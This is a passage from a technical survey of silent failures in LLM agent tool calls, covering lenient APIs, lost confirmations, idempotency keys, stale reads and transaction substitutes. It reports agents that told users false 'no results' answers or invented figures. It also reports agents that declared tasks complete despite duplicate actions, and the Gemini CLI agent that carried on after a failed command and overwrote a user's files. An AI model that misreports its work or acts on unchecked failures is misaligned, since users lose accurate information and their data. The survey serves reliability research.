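3. The last call gives it an altered value, such as "vice_president".

If the base call and the call with the valid value return the same result, the parameter has no visible effect on that query, so the probe cannot show whether the server ignores it. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of 135 parameters for this reason. Some of those servers may ignore the parameter every time, so the exclusion can only make silent failures look rarer than they are. They excluded another 22 because the server rejected even the valid value. For the remaining 71, they altered the valid values using fixed rules, such as replacing "us" with "usa", changing capital letters, or writing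 the range "51,200" as "51-200".

| Verdict | Reply to the altered value | Closest fault class |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A rejection | Refusal, close to fail-stop |
| Normalised | The same result as for the valid value | No fault |
| Silent empty | A success with no results | Omission of the whole result |
| Silent drop | A success with the same result as the base call | Omission of part of the request, which leads to a value fault in the reply |
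| Silent coercion | A success with some other result | Value fault |

In a silent drop, the server ignores one condition of the request and correctly answers the query that remains. Retrying, the usual remedy for omissions, fails for all three silent verdicts because the server interprets the same query with the same vocabulary and returns the same reply.

Whether the server is at fault is debatable, since the agent sent a term that the server does not accept. But if the documentation never lists the accepted terms, the fault is in the specification, by the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues.

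### Rules in schemas and rules in prose

Li and colleagues looked next at how API publishers write down their rules. Many use OpenAPI, a machine-readable format for describing APIs. An OpenAPI schema can list every value a parameter allows, called an enumeration, or set another constraint, such as a numeric range. Ordinary code can check a query against these constraints before sending it, but it can't enforce a rule that appears only in the description's text.

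The team audited 2,501 public OpenAPI documents containing 721,320 parameters. Only 7.5% of the parameters had an enumeration, and 15.2% had any constraint that software could check. In 40.1% of the documents, the prose stated at least one constraint that the schema lacked. This is a better indication of faults than the low shares of constrained parameters, because many parameters, such as a search phrase, need no constraint.

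In the live test, the team scored 219 altered calls to 27 vendors. Excluding the calls that the server normalised, the results depended on where the relevant rule was written. All 111 calls whose rule was in the schema returned an explicit error, while 44 of the 61 calls whose rule appeared only in prose failed silently.

Li and colleagues sent these calls through Monid, a service that gives customers access to many vendors' APIs, and they disclose that they are affiliated with the organization that operates it. Monid's own software raised 110 of the 111 errors behind the perfect score. It checks each query against the published schema, and it rejected those 110 before they reached the vendors. The comparison therefore shows that an intermediary can stop a bad query if the schema contains the rule, and that the queries it could not check often failed silently at the vendor. It does not show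 that vendors with good schemas run servers that report errors more reliably.

That conclusion suits a company that operates such an intermediary. However, the audit of public documents does not depend on Monid, and the team released an identifier for every live call so that others can check the results. To reduce false alarms, they repeated each rejection, because one vendor sends the same error code when a client makes requests too quickly. They also left out five endpoints whose base call gave a different result when repeated, since changing data can look like silent coercion.

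The rate of 44 in 61 is still rough, because several calls tested the same parameter and a few vendors produced most of the failures. Five vendors account for 48 of the 64 silent failures in the paper's breakdown by vendor, which apparently includes calls that the main result leaves out. The problem also occurs beyond Monid's vendors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports at least one silent fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs.

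### What agents did with the empty results

To see whether agents run into these failures, Li and colleagues gave twelve models short requests such as "Find engineers at US companies." The models included Grok 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Large, Amazon's Nova Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, which usually did not call the tool. The requests involved three parameters of a people-search endpoint, and the rules for all three were written only in prose.

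The descriptions of two parameters listed the accepted terms, and the models used an unaccepted term in only 9 of 178 calls. Asked for people with a "verified" email address, they chose the endpoint's term, "valid", all 23 times. The description of the third parameter, the person's department, gave "executive" as an example but omitted the other 17 accepted terms, and the models used an unaccepted term in all 88 calls. Li and colleagues had picked requests whose obvious wording the endpoint does not accept, so this is not the failure rate for everyday queries. A request for marketing staff would have worked, because "marketing" is an accepted term.

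In a second experiment, the agents read the results and answered the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result, usually for a question whose true answer is in the millions. Li and colleagues count a failure as detected if the agent tried another value before answering. This happened in 11 of the 94 runs (12%), and none of these attempts recovered a result. Agents looking for security staff tried "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was "it".

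One agent looking for engineers tried to repair its query by removing the filter altogether, and received 42,619,384 results. If it had reported that figure as the number of engineers, the effect would have been the same as if the API had silently dropped the filter.

In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people exist. A Google model answered, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12% of the runs, or about eleven, the agent invented a figure, and one model produced eight of those. Kaynar and colleagues would have counted both kinds of answer as fabrications. They found a fabrication rate of 19.8% for valid but empty results.

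Most answers did include a hedge, such as the warning in answers from Anthropic's models that the filter might need a different value. The 12% detection rate therefore understates how often answers mentioned a possible problem. But these warnings were little help to users, who had less information than the agent and no access to the endpoint.

### Listing the allowed values

Li and colleagues then added the accepted departments to the schema as an enumeration and repeated the requests. Misses fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89, and from 9 of 178 to 1 of 176 for the two parameters with fuller descriptions. The improvement was similar across model families, sizes and prices, which supports Li and colleagues' view that the problem lay in the interface, not the models.

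An enumeration lets the model choose from a list of valid values and lets ordinary code reject any value not on the list. In this experiment, nearly all the benefit came from showing the model the list, since only 3 of 395 calls contained a value outside it. Input validation changes the fault class of those 3 calls by refusing them before they reach the vendor, which would have returned a false "none". The experiments with broken tools showed that agents handle refusals better than false empty results.

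A rejection is more useful if it explains what to do next. All 113 rejections by Monid's software named the parameter and listed its legal values. The 14 rejections from vendors contained only the words "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which leave an agent to guess what to change. MineOS's *List discovered AI agents* documents a commercial endpoint that returns a total of 0 when a query has no matches, but returns an error listing the accepted values when certain parameters have an unrecognized value. However, the same endpoint reduces an excessive page size to 1,000 rows instead of rejecting it.

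Zhao and colleagues tested a similar remedy in a simulated shop, where they added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. The original lookup returned only the first match. When that was the other customer, 13 agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers replaced this lookup with one that returns an error and asks for a street address if two customers match. The new lookup prevents changes to the wrong account when the user is truthful and knows the street. It did not reduce the share of completed tasks, which was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% without a second customer.

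Validation at the API helps little if the tool connecting the agent to the API discards the signal. Zhao and colleagues had a Gemini Flash model examine the code of 418 lookup tools. Among tools for general use that limit how many records they return, about two in five gave no sign that more might exist. One of these tools, a wrapper for the payment company Stripe's API, drops the field that shows whether there are more records.

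### The case for lenient APIs

Many APIs ignore unknown input by design. The idea goes back to the robustness principle, an early internet rule that a program should follow the specification strictly in the messages it sends but tolerate mistakes in the messages it receives. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) traces the principle to a specification whose writers expected readers to interpret it in different ways. Tolerance let imperfect programs work together in the internet's early years.

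Some standards even require services to drop parameters silently. In astronomy, IVOA's *Table Access Protocol Version 1.0* (2011) requires services to ignore a spurious parameter in an otherwise correct request and forbids them to report an error. IVOA's *Simple Spectral Access Protocol Version 1.1* (2012) likewise requires a valid response when a client sends parameters that the server does not recognize.

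HL7, which publishes the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, recommends that servers ignore unknown search parameters, partly because software between client and server may add parameters that the client does not control. To compensate, the standard requires the server to state in its reply which parameters it used, and requires clients to check. A harness can do this in a few lines of code, so it can detect an ignored parameter without the server having to reject the search. However, the check does not catch unknown values. If a search contains an unknown medical code, HL7 advises the server to process the search and return an empty result, and a warning is optional.

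People who build these systems disagree about how a server should handle parameters it does not support. The developer Chris Moesel said in FHIR Chat's *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (2020) that ignoring them is dangerous, at least in healthcare. Grahame Grieve, in FHIR Chat's *Unsupported search parameters* (2016), opposed forcing all servers to choose one policy for parameters that they recognize but do not support.

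Strict checking of requests can break working software. Medplum's *Issues with FHIR General parameters*, a support thread, shows a server rejecting a request for a care plan because of a parameter that only set the format of the reply. An engineer's article, *Web APIs*, describes programs that have sent a useless field for years without trouble and would stop working if the server began to reject it. The article still recommends strict checking for most endpoints. It gives the example of a client that requests an access token, a kind of temporary password, and writes "expires" instead of "expires_in". A lenient server ignores the misnamed field and issues a token that never expires.

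Thomson and Schinazi also favor strictness where people can update their software. They argue that silently accepting faulty input lets errors become entrenched until every new program has to accommodate them. In its *RESTful API and Event Guidelines*, the online retailer Zalando tells API designers to reject unknown input and describes this as a deliberate departure from the robustness principle.

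The arguments for strictness seem stronger for agents. Strictness mainly causes problems for old programs that nobody maintains, whereas an agent writes each query afresh and can correct it within seconds if the error lists the allowed values. A server can treat the two differently. HL7 defines a request header that clients can use to request strict handling, although servers may ignore it. A harness could send that header with every search while older clients continue as before.

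### What a schema cannot catch

An enumeration helps only if it lists every accepted value. One car-sales endpoint in SilentProbe described its condition parameter as "used or new", although it also accepts "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 calls and received plausible listings of the wrong kind. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. Their probe cannot detect it, because the query is valid and the result is not empty. A complete enumeration removed the problem, but one that listed only "used" and "new" would have made it worse, because a validator would then have rejected the correct term.

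The department list may have the same weakness. The accepted terms that Li and colleagues found by trial and error include "it", "product" and "research" but nothing for engineers. An agent limited to that list may search a neighboring department instead and get real people with the wrong jobs. Because such a search still returns rows, the fall to 0 of 89 misses shows only that the empty replies stopped, and some answers may still have been wrong.

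Lists also change, and a new value in a reply may break clients that expect a closed set. Zalando therefore recommends enumerations only for values that will never need an addition, and otherwise a list of examples that the publisher can extend. The conflict with the SilentProbe remedy is limited, because the same guidelines allow publishers to extend an enumeration that applies only to input, and say that servers should reject input that is not among the listed examples. But a general-purpose validator such as Monid's would not enforce a list of examples, so each vendor would have to do so itself.

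Some rules relate several parameters, such as the rule that a start date must precede an end date. *Specification and Automated Analysis of Inter-Parameter Dependencies in Web APIs* (2020) notes that OpenAPI has little or no support for such rules.

A call can also be valid and still request the wrong thing. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on calendar tasks. All of the calls matched the schema, but the share that had the intended effect fell from 91.5% when the prompt only described the format to 48.0% when software restricted the model's output to text that fits the schema. A validator would have accepted all the wrong calls. Larger models may not show this drop.

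*Gecko* (2026) describes a simulation environment that can check API calls in two steps. Code first tests the required fields, types and limits in the schema. A language model can then read the descriptions and check whether the call follows rules that appear only in prose. This second check could catch a department missing from a list in the text, but it can't help with the 29.4% of parameters in the public audit that had neither a constraint nor a description.

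## Lost confirmations and stale reads

When an agent misunderstands a search, it is misinformed, but the outside system hasn't changed. When the agent changes something, it can also be wrong about what it has done. Suppose it requests the $80 refund, the payment system sends the money, and the network loses the confirmation. The agent receives only a timeout, as it would if the request had been lost. Retrying would pay the customer twice. If the agent gives up, it will report a failure, and someone at the shop may then issue a second refund by hand. But if the request never arrived, giving up leaves the customer without a refund.

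This fault is visible at first because the request times out. The failure becomes silent when the agent repeats the request, receives a normal confirmation of the second refund, and reports that it has refunded $80.

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a real incident of this kind. On 1 May 2026, an outside service sent an agent system a message that started a run. The system accepted the message, but an intermediate server returned an error, so the sender repeated the message eight seconds later. The developers shipped a fix the same day. If an identical message arrives within 30 seconds, the system now returns the original response instead of starting another run.

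### The two generals problem

This is an old problem in network theory. Two armies on opposite sides of a city must attack at the same hour, because either would lose alone. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. The first general proposes an attack at nine. He doesn't know whether the proposal arrived, so he needs a confirmation. The second general sends one, but doesn't know whether it arrived, so he needs a confirmation of the confirmation.

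No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If some exchange could, it would include a last message. The general who sent it can't tell whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The plan therefore has to work even if the enemy captures the messenger, which makes the last message unnecessary. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and eventually all of them, but generals who never communicate can't agree on an hour. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published this argument in 1975, with gangsters in place of generals, and Jim Gray named the problem in 1978.

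As with two generals planning a joint attack, extra confirmations will not make the agent and the payment system certain of what the other knows. But a refund doesn't require both to be certain at the same moment. The shop only needs the refund to happen once, which is possible if repeating the request doesn't issue a second refund.

### How often an action takes effect

Engineers describe three policies by the number of effects they allow:

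- At-most-once execution: the client sends the request once and never repeats it. The refund happens once or not at all.
- At-least-once execution: the client repeats the request until it receives a confirmation. The refund happens once or more.
- Effectively-once execution: the client repeats the request until it receives a confirmation, and the server recognizes the repeats. The request may arrive five times, but the refund happens once. Many papers call this exactly-once.

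Some actions are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, so at-least-once execution is safe for it. A refund usually isn't, so the payment system needs an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with the request. The system stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result without sending more money.

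### A wrapper that checks before it retries

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana combine keys with a check of the outside system. They call a tool atomic if its reply accurately describes how the call changed the system, and they list four ways real tools fail to meet this definition.

| Failure mode | What happens | Closest fault class |
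|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The server has begun or finished the action, but no reply arrives in time | Omission or timing fault |
| Delayed visibility | The action succeeds, but a later lookup returns the old state | Stale read |
| Partial success | Only some of the steps take effect, and the reply may still indicate success | Value fault (wrong state transition) |
| Stale conflict | Another program has changed the data since the agent read it, and the action fails | Refusal, after a stale read |

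Their wrapper, a layer of code around each tool, checks the system's state after an action, S′, against a postcondition, C. C(S′) equals 1 if every intended effect is fully present and 0 otherwise. For a task that records an invoice, C(S′) is 1 only if the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. A check that looked only for the row would accept a row that the server had only partly written. Someone has to write C for each action, because the API call alone does not specify what the action should achieve.

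The postcondition for activating a customer requires an active status and a recorded activation time. It doesn't count welcome messages, although the task calls for exactly one. Similarly, the condition "a refund exists on this order" is true whether there has been one refund or two. To detect duplicates, a postcondition has to count the messages or refunds.

A verifier checks the postcondition and returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" covers cases where the change may have happened but is not yet visible. The verifier only reads, so the wrapper can safely run it repeatedly.

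The key is a hash, a short code computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval:

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time interval)

The time interval lets the agent make the same payment again next month, but it also creates two risks. If the agent issues the call again just after an interval ends, the repeat gets a new key and the server treats it as a new payment. If a customer is owed two equal refunds within one interval, the server will discard the second.

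### One refund, step by step

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The wrapper sends the refund request with key k.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a definite failure, the wrapper passes it on and stops.
3. If the outcome is ambiguous, as after a timeout, the wrapper waits and then runs the verifier.
4. If the verifier returns "true", the wrapper reports success. If it returns "unknown", the wrapper begins another round at step 2. If it returns "false", the wrapper sends the request again with the same key and begins another round.
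5. After N rounds without a result, the wrapper reports failure.

Suppose N is 3 and the payment system makes the refund, but the network loses the reply. In the first round, the verifier reads a copy of the database, detects that the copy is out of date, and returns "unknown". In the second round, it finds the $80 refund and returns "true". The wrapper reports success, and the customer has received one refund.

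Suppose that in the first round the verifier takes the missing record as proof that no refund was made and returns "false". The wrapper then sends a second request. If the payment system honors keys, it recognizes k and returns the result of the first refund. Otherwise, it pays another $80.

The algorithm has three weak points. It never verifies a reply that reports success, so a false confirmation goes undetected. It also reports "unknown" as "failure" when the rounds run out. If N is 1 and the wrapper resends the request, the loop ends before the wrapper reads the second reply, so a successful retry counts as a failure. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana allowed one retry per call. Their program may differ from the printed algorithm, but their results would not reveal this mistake because they measured success from the state of the simulated system.

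### Three hundred simulated runs

The experiment used one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and two simulated tasks: activating a customer and recording an invoice. Mansoor and colleagues compared the wrapper with a baseline agent at three fault levels, with 25 runs per combination. The probability of a timeout, for example, was 5% at the low level, 20% at the medium and 35% at the high.

| Task | Fault level | Success, baseline (%) | Success, wrapper (%) | Duplicates, baseline (%) | Duplicates, wrapper (%) |
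|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84 | 100 | 44 | 16 |
| Activate customer | High | 64 | 100 | 72 | 20 |
| Record invoice | Low | 100 | 100 | 32 | 0 |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96 | 96 | 52 | 16 |
| Record invoice | High | 96 | 100 | 76 | 20 |

The fall in duplicates at the high level is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. With 25 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 39% for the 20% rate and about 52% to 86% for the 72% rate. Even zero duplicates in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of 13%. The paper describes the reduction as significant in all settings, but two of the six comparisons narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold, with p-values of 0.0502 and 0.0622.

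The baseline was also unusually weak, because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The experiment therefore compares a good policy with a deliberately bad one, and provides little evidence of how often an agent without such instructions would duplicate an action.

The remaining duplicates probably occurred because some simulated tools ignored the keys or because the model issued new calls under new keys. If the tools had honored the keys, no single call could have taken effect twice, even when repeated.

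In a separate test on customer activation, Mansoor and colleagues removed parts of the wrapper. The success rate was about 58% for the baseline, 80% for a version that checked but never retried, and 72% for the full wrapper. The duplicate rates were about 42%, 20% and 28%, respectively. The two rates add up to 100% for each version, so apparently no run failed because an action was missing. If so, retries had nothing to repair, and each one risked creating a duplicate. But in a system that often loses requests before they arrive, checking without retrying would leave many tasks undone.

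Mansoor and colleagues do not state how many runs this test had. With 50 runs per version, the gap between 80% and 72% would be only four runs, which chance could easily produce. The test is evidence for checking before a retry, but it does not establish which of the two versions that check is better.

### When the request is still on its way

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested verification on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and social media, and keeps a hidden ledger of every effect. Li ran nine models through 25,930 episodes. An episode counts as an exactly-once success if the agent completed the task and no action took effect more times than it should have.

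A wrapper modeled on that of Mansoor and colleagues hardly changed the exactly-once rate, which went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, and rose from 59% to 62% for Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Stronger models already check before they retry. After a lost confirmation, the six strongest duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for two weaker models. Li's instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once, and without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across the faults that a check can resolve.

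The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes when the timed-out request was still in transit and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 published a post on LinkedIn and received a timeout. The agent listed the recent posts, didn't find its own, and published again. The first post also appeared after the agent had reported the task complete. In the same situation, GPT-6 Astra consulted a simulated human operator and left a single post.

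Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Suppose the refund request never arrived. Any policy that completes the task must eventually resend it, say after ten minutes. Now suppose the original request will instead take effect after eleven minutes. Until then every lookup gives the same result as in the first case, so the policy again resends after ten minutes, and the customer receives two refunds.

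Waiting before checking works if the delay has a short, known limit. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited 120 seconds before checking achieved 99% exactly-once success. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour achieved only 84%, and an episode took 50 simulated minutes on average. When every action supported idempotency keys and the harness attached them, success was 94% and an episode took 1.5 minutes.

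Keys also prevent duplicates when the network delivers one request twice. No check can catch this fault, since the agent receives an ordinary confirmation and has no reason to look. The six strongest models produced duplicates in 74% of these episodes because most actions in LIMBO did not accept a key. When Li gave four models a version in which every action accepted one, their duplicate rate for this fault fell from 74% to 7%.

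Agents rarely noticed the damage. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, they reported the task as completed.

### Who should make the key

A key works only if the server stores it in the same database transaction as the effect. If the payment system saved the key first and then crashed, it would refuse a retry even though it had never sent the refund. If it sent the money first, it could crash before saving the key and pay again on the retry. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that saves the key and makes the change together, so that either both persist or neither does. If the reply is lost, the client marks the outcome as unknown, then either asks the server about the key or repeats the request with the same key.

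Recovery depends more on whether servers honor idempotency keys than on whether clients send them. *UndoBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on twelve workflows, counting only tasks that the agents could otherwise complete. The agents recovered from 33.20% of faults when only some servers honored the keys, and from 97.24% when every server removed duplicates, with no duplicate in 960 runs.

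The client must also reuse the same key when it retries, and models don't do this reliably. In LIMBO, none of the 432 late requests that the agent repeated under the original key produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent changed the key for the retry, and both produced duplicates.

In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found that a label alone can mislead a model. They told GPT-5.6 Luna that a call had timed out, gave it the valid original key and stated the rules for retrying. The prompt also displayed a second, invalid key. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when they called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

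Ordinary code can instead derive the key from the content of the request, as Mansoor and colleagues do. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) points out that this would suppress legitimate repeats and would not stop an action that was wrong the first time. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry. That seems better, though the harness still has to decide whether two similar calls are for one intended action or two.

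### Eventual consistency

Every check so far assumes that a lookup returns the current state, but many services don't guarantee this. Under eventual consistency, all copies of a record will return the latest value at some point after changes stop. The guarantee sets no deadline and doesn't cover lookups in the meantime. Operators accept this because any copy can answer a request, even when the others are slow or unreachable.

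A check made right after a write is therefore the most likely to mislead, because it may read a copy that does not yet show the refund.

In LIMBO, the sent-mail folder lagged by up to two minutes and the list of posts on one social network by up to three minutes. Li found that agents that had lost a confirmation and checked before repeating the action created duplicates in 13.4% of episodes if the lookup could lag, and in 0.8% if it was always current. When Li removed the statements about lag from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate in a matched set of episodes rose from 22% to 34%.

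Waiting for the documented lag did not always prevent duplicates. Of the agents that lost track of a request still in transit, 123 waited at least a minute before repeating it, and all of them created a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were using lookups that lag. They counted the lag from the moment of the error, but it begins when the change takes effect, and they could not know when that would be.

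The six strongest models duplicated actions more often with only a lagging lookup (31% of actions) than with no lookup (13%). Without a lookup, they usually asked the simulated operator, who always knew the truth. A real employee might consult the same lagging screen, so the 13% figure may be too low.

### Four defences against stale data

The simplest defence against stale reads is to read from the primary copy, which accepts all changes. Its answers include every change it has made, but it has to serve more requests, and no other copy can replace it when it is unavailable. It also can't show the effect of a request that hasn't reached it yet. Even with a wrapper that could see the true current state, Li found that requests still in transit led to duplicates in 46% of episodes.

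Version numbers turn a stale read from a silent fault into a detectable one. The database raises an order's version number with each change and includes the number in its replies. If the confirmation of a refund gives version 8 and a later lookup returns version 7, the harness can detect that the lookup is out of date and wait. This doesn't work after a lost confirmation, because the agent never received the new version number.

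A conditional write covers that case. The agent reads the order at version 7 and asks the payment system to refund $80 only if the order is still at version 7. The server compares the version numbers and makes the change in a single step. If the agent sends the same conditional request twice, the first to arrive raises the version to 8 and the server refuses the second, however late it arrives. The same check blocks a write based on data that a colleague has since changed, so the "stale conflict" that Mansoor and colleagues list as a failure mode can be a sign that the safeguard is working. The agent can't tell from the refusal who made the change, so it has to read the order again. Conditional writes also don't prevent an agent from telling a customer "you have no refunds" on the basis of an old copy, because that involves no write for the server to refuse.

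Systems use expiry times for answers of that kind. A cache, a stored copy of earlier results, keeps each item for a set period and then fetches it again. In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) measured the effect on an agent that answers questions about a simulated company's software licenses. They count a freshness error when an answer is wrong now but was correct when the system last fetched the data. The system refreshed user accounts and license assignments daily, prices weekly and contract terms monthly.

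| Age of the cache | Freshness errors with scheduled refresh | Freshness errors without refresh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 of 180 | 7 of 180 |
| 28 days | 4 of 180 | 45 of 180 |

Without refreshes, the share of correct answers in the 28-day test fell from 65.0% to 36.7%. All four errors that remained with refreshes involved prices. Contract terms were 29 days old in that test but caused no errors, because they rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that an expiry time should depend on how often the data changes, not how important it seems. They tested one model on synthetic data, so the error counts won't apply to real companies, though the reasoning should.

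### Old results in an agent's own context

The earlier tool results in an agent's conversation also act as a cache, usually one without expiry times. If a user asks about a flight's status at nine and again at noon, the answer from nine is still in the model's input, and the model must determine whether it is current.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compares models' decisions about whether to repeat a tool call with human judgment. The researchers wrote conversations in 76 settings, from stock trading to archives, and varied the time before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from the earlier result. The researchers tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and the Qwen3 family. On a scale where random guessing scores 50%, no model did much better than 55% without timestamps on the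 messages, and none scored above 65% with them.

Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people thought a new call was necessary. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, as if more messages meant more time had passed. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder that time matters had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3, and further training on human judgments greatly improved several smaller open models. The models tested are now old, and the results do not show how the strongest current ones would do.

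Newer models have trouble with a related task. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes an agent's available commands while it is working and counts how often it tries one that no longer exists. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 2.33 times per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. Adding a memory of past results reduced the count for Gemini to 0.44, but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2.38 to 2.76. An invalid command tends to produce a visible error, whereas using an old price does not.

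An agent can also have the latest value and still not act on it. In the hardest tests of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system supplied the latest value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in only 30. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a user's circumstances change, found that a model may recognize a memory as outdated and still not apply the new information. These results are a reason to have the harness check freshness where possible. Ordinary code can record when each result arrived, compare its age with an expiry time and repeat the call if the result has expired, without relying on the model to track time.

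### Sagas, checkpoints and durable execution

Many tasks involve several changes that belong together. A database uses a transaction to make either all the changes or none. An agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car deals with three companies, so no single database can cancel the first two bookings if the third fails. Software for agents has borrowed several substitutes for transactions.

| Method | What happens after a failure | What it cannot undo |
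|---|---|---|
| Saga | It runs a compensating action for each completed step | Steps with no compensating action |
| Checkpoint | It restores the agent's saved state | Changes outside the agent |
| Durable execution | It resumes from a log of completed steps | An outside action that finished before the log recorded it |
| Gated transaction | It discards the actions it was holding back and compensates for the others | An action it has already released |

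A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones, each with an action meant to undo its effects, such as cancelling the hotel booking. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this idea to agents and criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for leaving parts of the process to a language model, which can itself make mistakes. Compensation also doesn't fully undo an action. The hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and other customers may have found it full before the cancellation. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

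*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* notes that compensation also depends on knowing which steps took effect. If the hotel's confirmation never arrives, the saga cannot determine whether there is a booking to cancel. In that study, agents that deleted records without guidance did further harm.

Checkpoints and logs can similarly fail to match what an agent has done. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) considers an agent that crashes between making a payment and saving its progress. Neither order is safe by itself. If the agent pays first, it may return to the old checkpoint and pay again. If it saves first, it may skip a payment that it never made. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes the corresponding theoretical limit. The designers of Durable Functions, a system for durable execution, proved that part of it behaves as if no faults had occurred. Their proof excludes calls to outside services, because repeated attempts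 can produce visible duplicates.

Recovery also requires reconciliation, which means querying the outside system to find out what happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's runtime at chosen moments and removed one safeguard at a time, replaying recorded model responses so that only the safeguards varied. With a log and idempotency keys but no reconciliation, the runtime produced no duplicates, but it could not determine the outcome in any of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action. The full version resolved such cases, but it processed actions at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. It marked an action as finished only if it had saved evidence, and when Xu blocked the saving of evidence, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved.

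### Holding back the email

No compensating action can recall an email that someone has read. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore sort actions by whether the system can reverse or postpone them. In their travel example, Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them. It holds the confirmation email and reports to the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and deletes the unsent email.

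Atomix holds the email until no earlier work on the same bookings is pending and the agent's software has declared that it will add no further actions to the transaction. If an earlier transaction changes something the current one has read, Atomix aborts the current one and can retry it. This also protects against stale reads among agents that all work through Atomix.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix and other methods on 500 emails that should not have gone out, for reasons such as a later step failing, timing out or relying on stale data. A saga sent 400 of them, and a system that restored checkpoints sent 200. Atomix sent none, and it delivered all 500 valid emails in a parallel test. Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more custom code for each tool. The count excludes messages that the provider sent before Atomix recorded the call.

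Atomix's advantage comes from holding actions back, not from recovery in general. On 30 customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1, where 30% of tool calls had a fault, Atomix completed 57% without leftover errors and the checkpoint system completed 53%, a difference of one task. The other methods completed 0% to 7%.

The protection also depends on labeling tools correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues classified the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid messages. Every call must also pass through Atomix, which can't check email that an agent sends another way. Finally, an action can't wait if the next step needs its real result, such as a reply to the email.

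Atomix also can't guarantee that a transaction with two irreversible actions will complete both or neither. Suppose a transaction must send a bank transfer and an email announcing it. Atomix releases them one after the other, and the second may fail permanently after the first has gone through. Atomix can retry, stop and record which action succeeded, but it can't undo the first one. Preventing this would require the bank and the mail provider to support a protocol in which both prepare their actions and neither carries them out until both are ready. Ordinary email servers and most web APIs don't offer one.

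## Agents that report success when the database shows none

Lost confirmations and outdated copies leave an agent misinformed about what it has done. But an agent can also receive accurate replies and still tell the user something false, which from the user's side is a value fault in the agent. Idempotency keys and version numbers don't help here, because they protect only the exchange between the agent and the tool.

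### Two incidents in July 2025

While trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to his account, relayed in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. When the destination of a move does not exist, Windows renames the file instead, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.

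The agent later wrote that the first command had "likely failed silently", in a message that Gupta published as anuraag2601 in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. This was a guess, and the model had already misread the situation. If the command did return an error, the agent ignored it. The move commands are a clearer case. Windows carried them out by its own rules, so a report of success would have been true, but the agent was wrong about what it meant.

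Listing the directory after the first command would have shown that the new folder was missing. A check after the first move would still have been in time, because that move had only renamed the first file.

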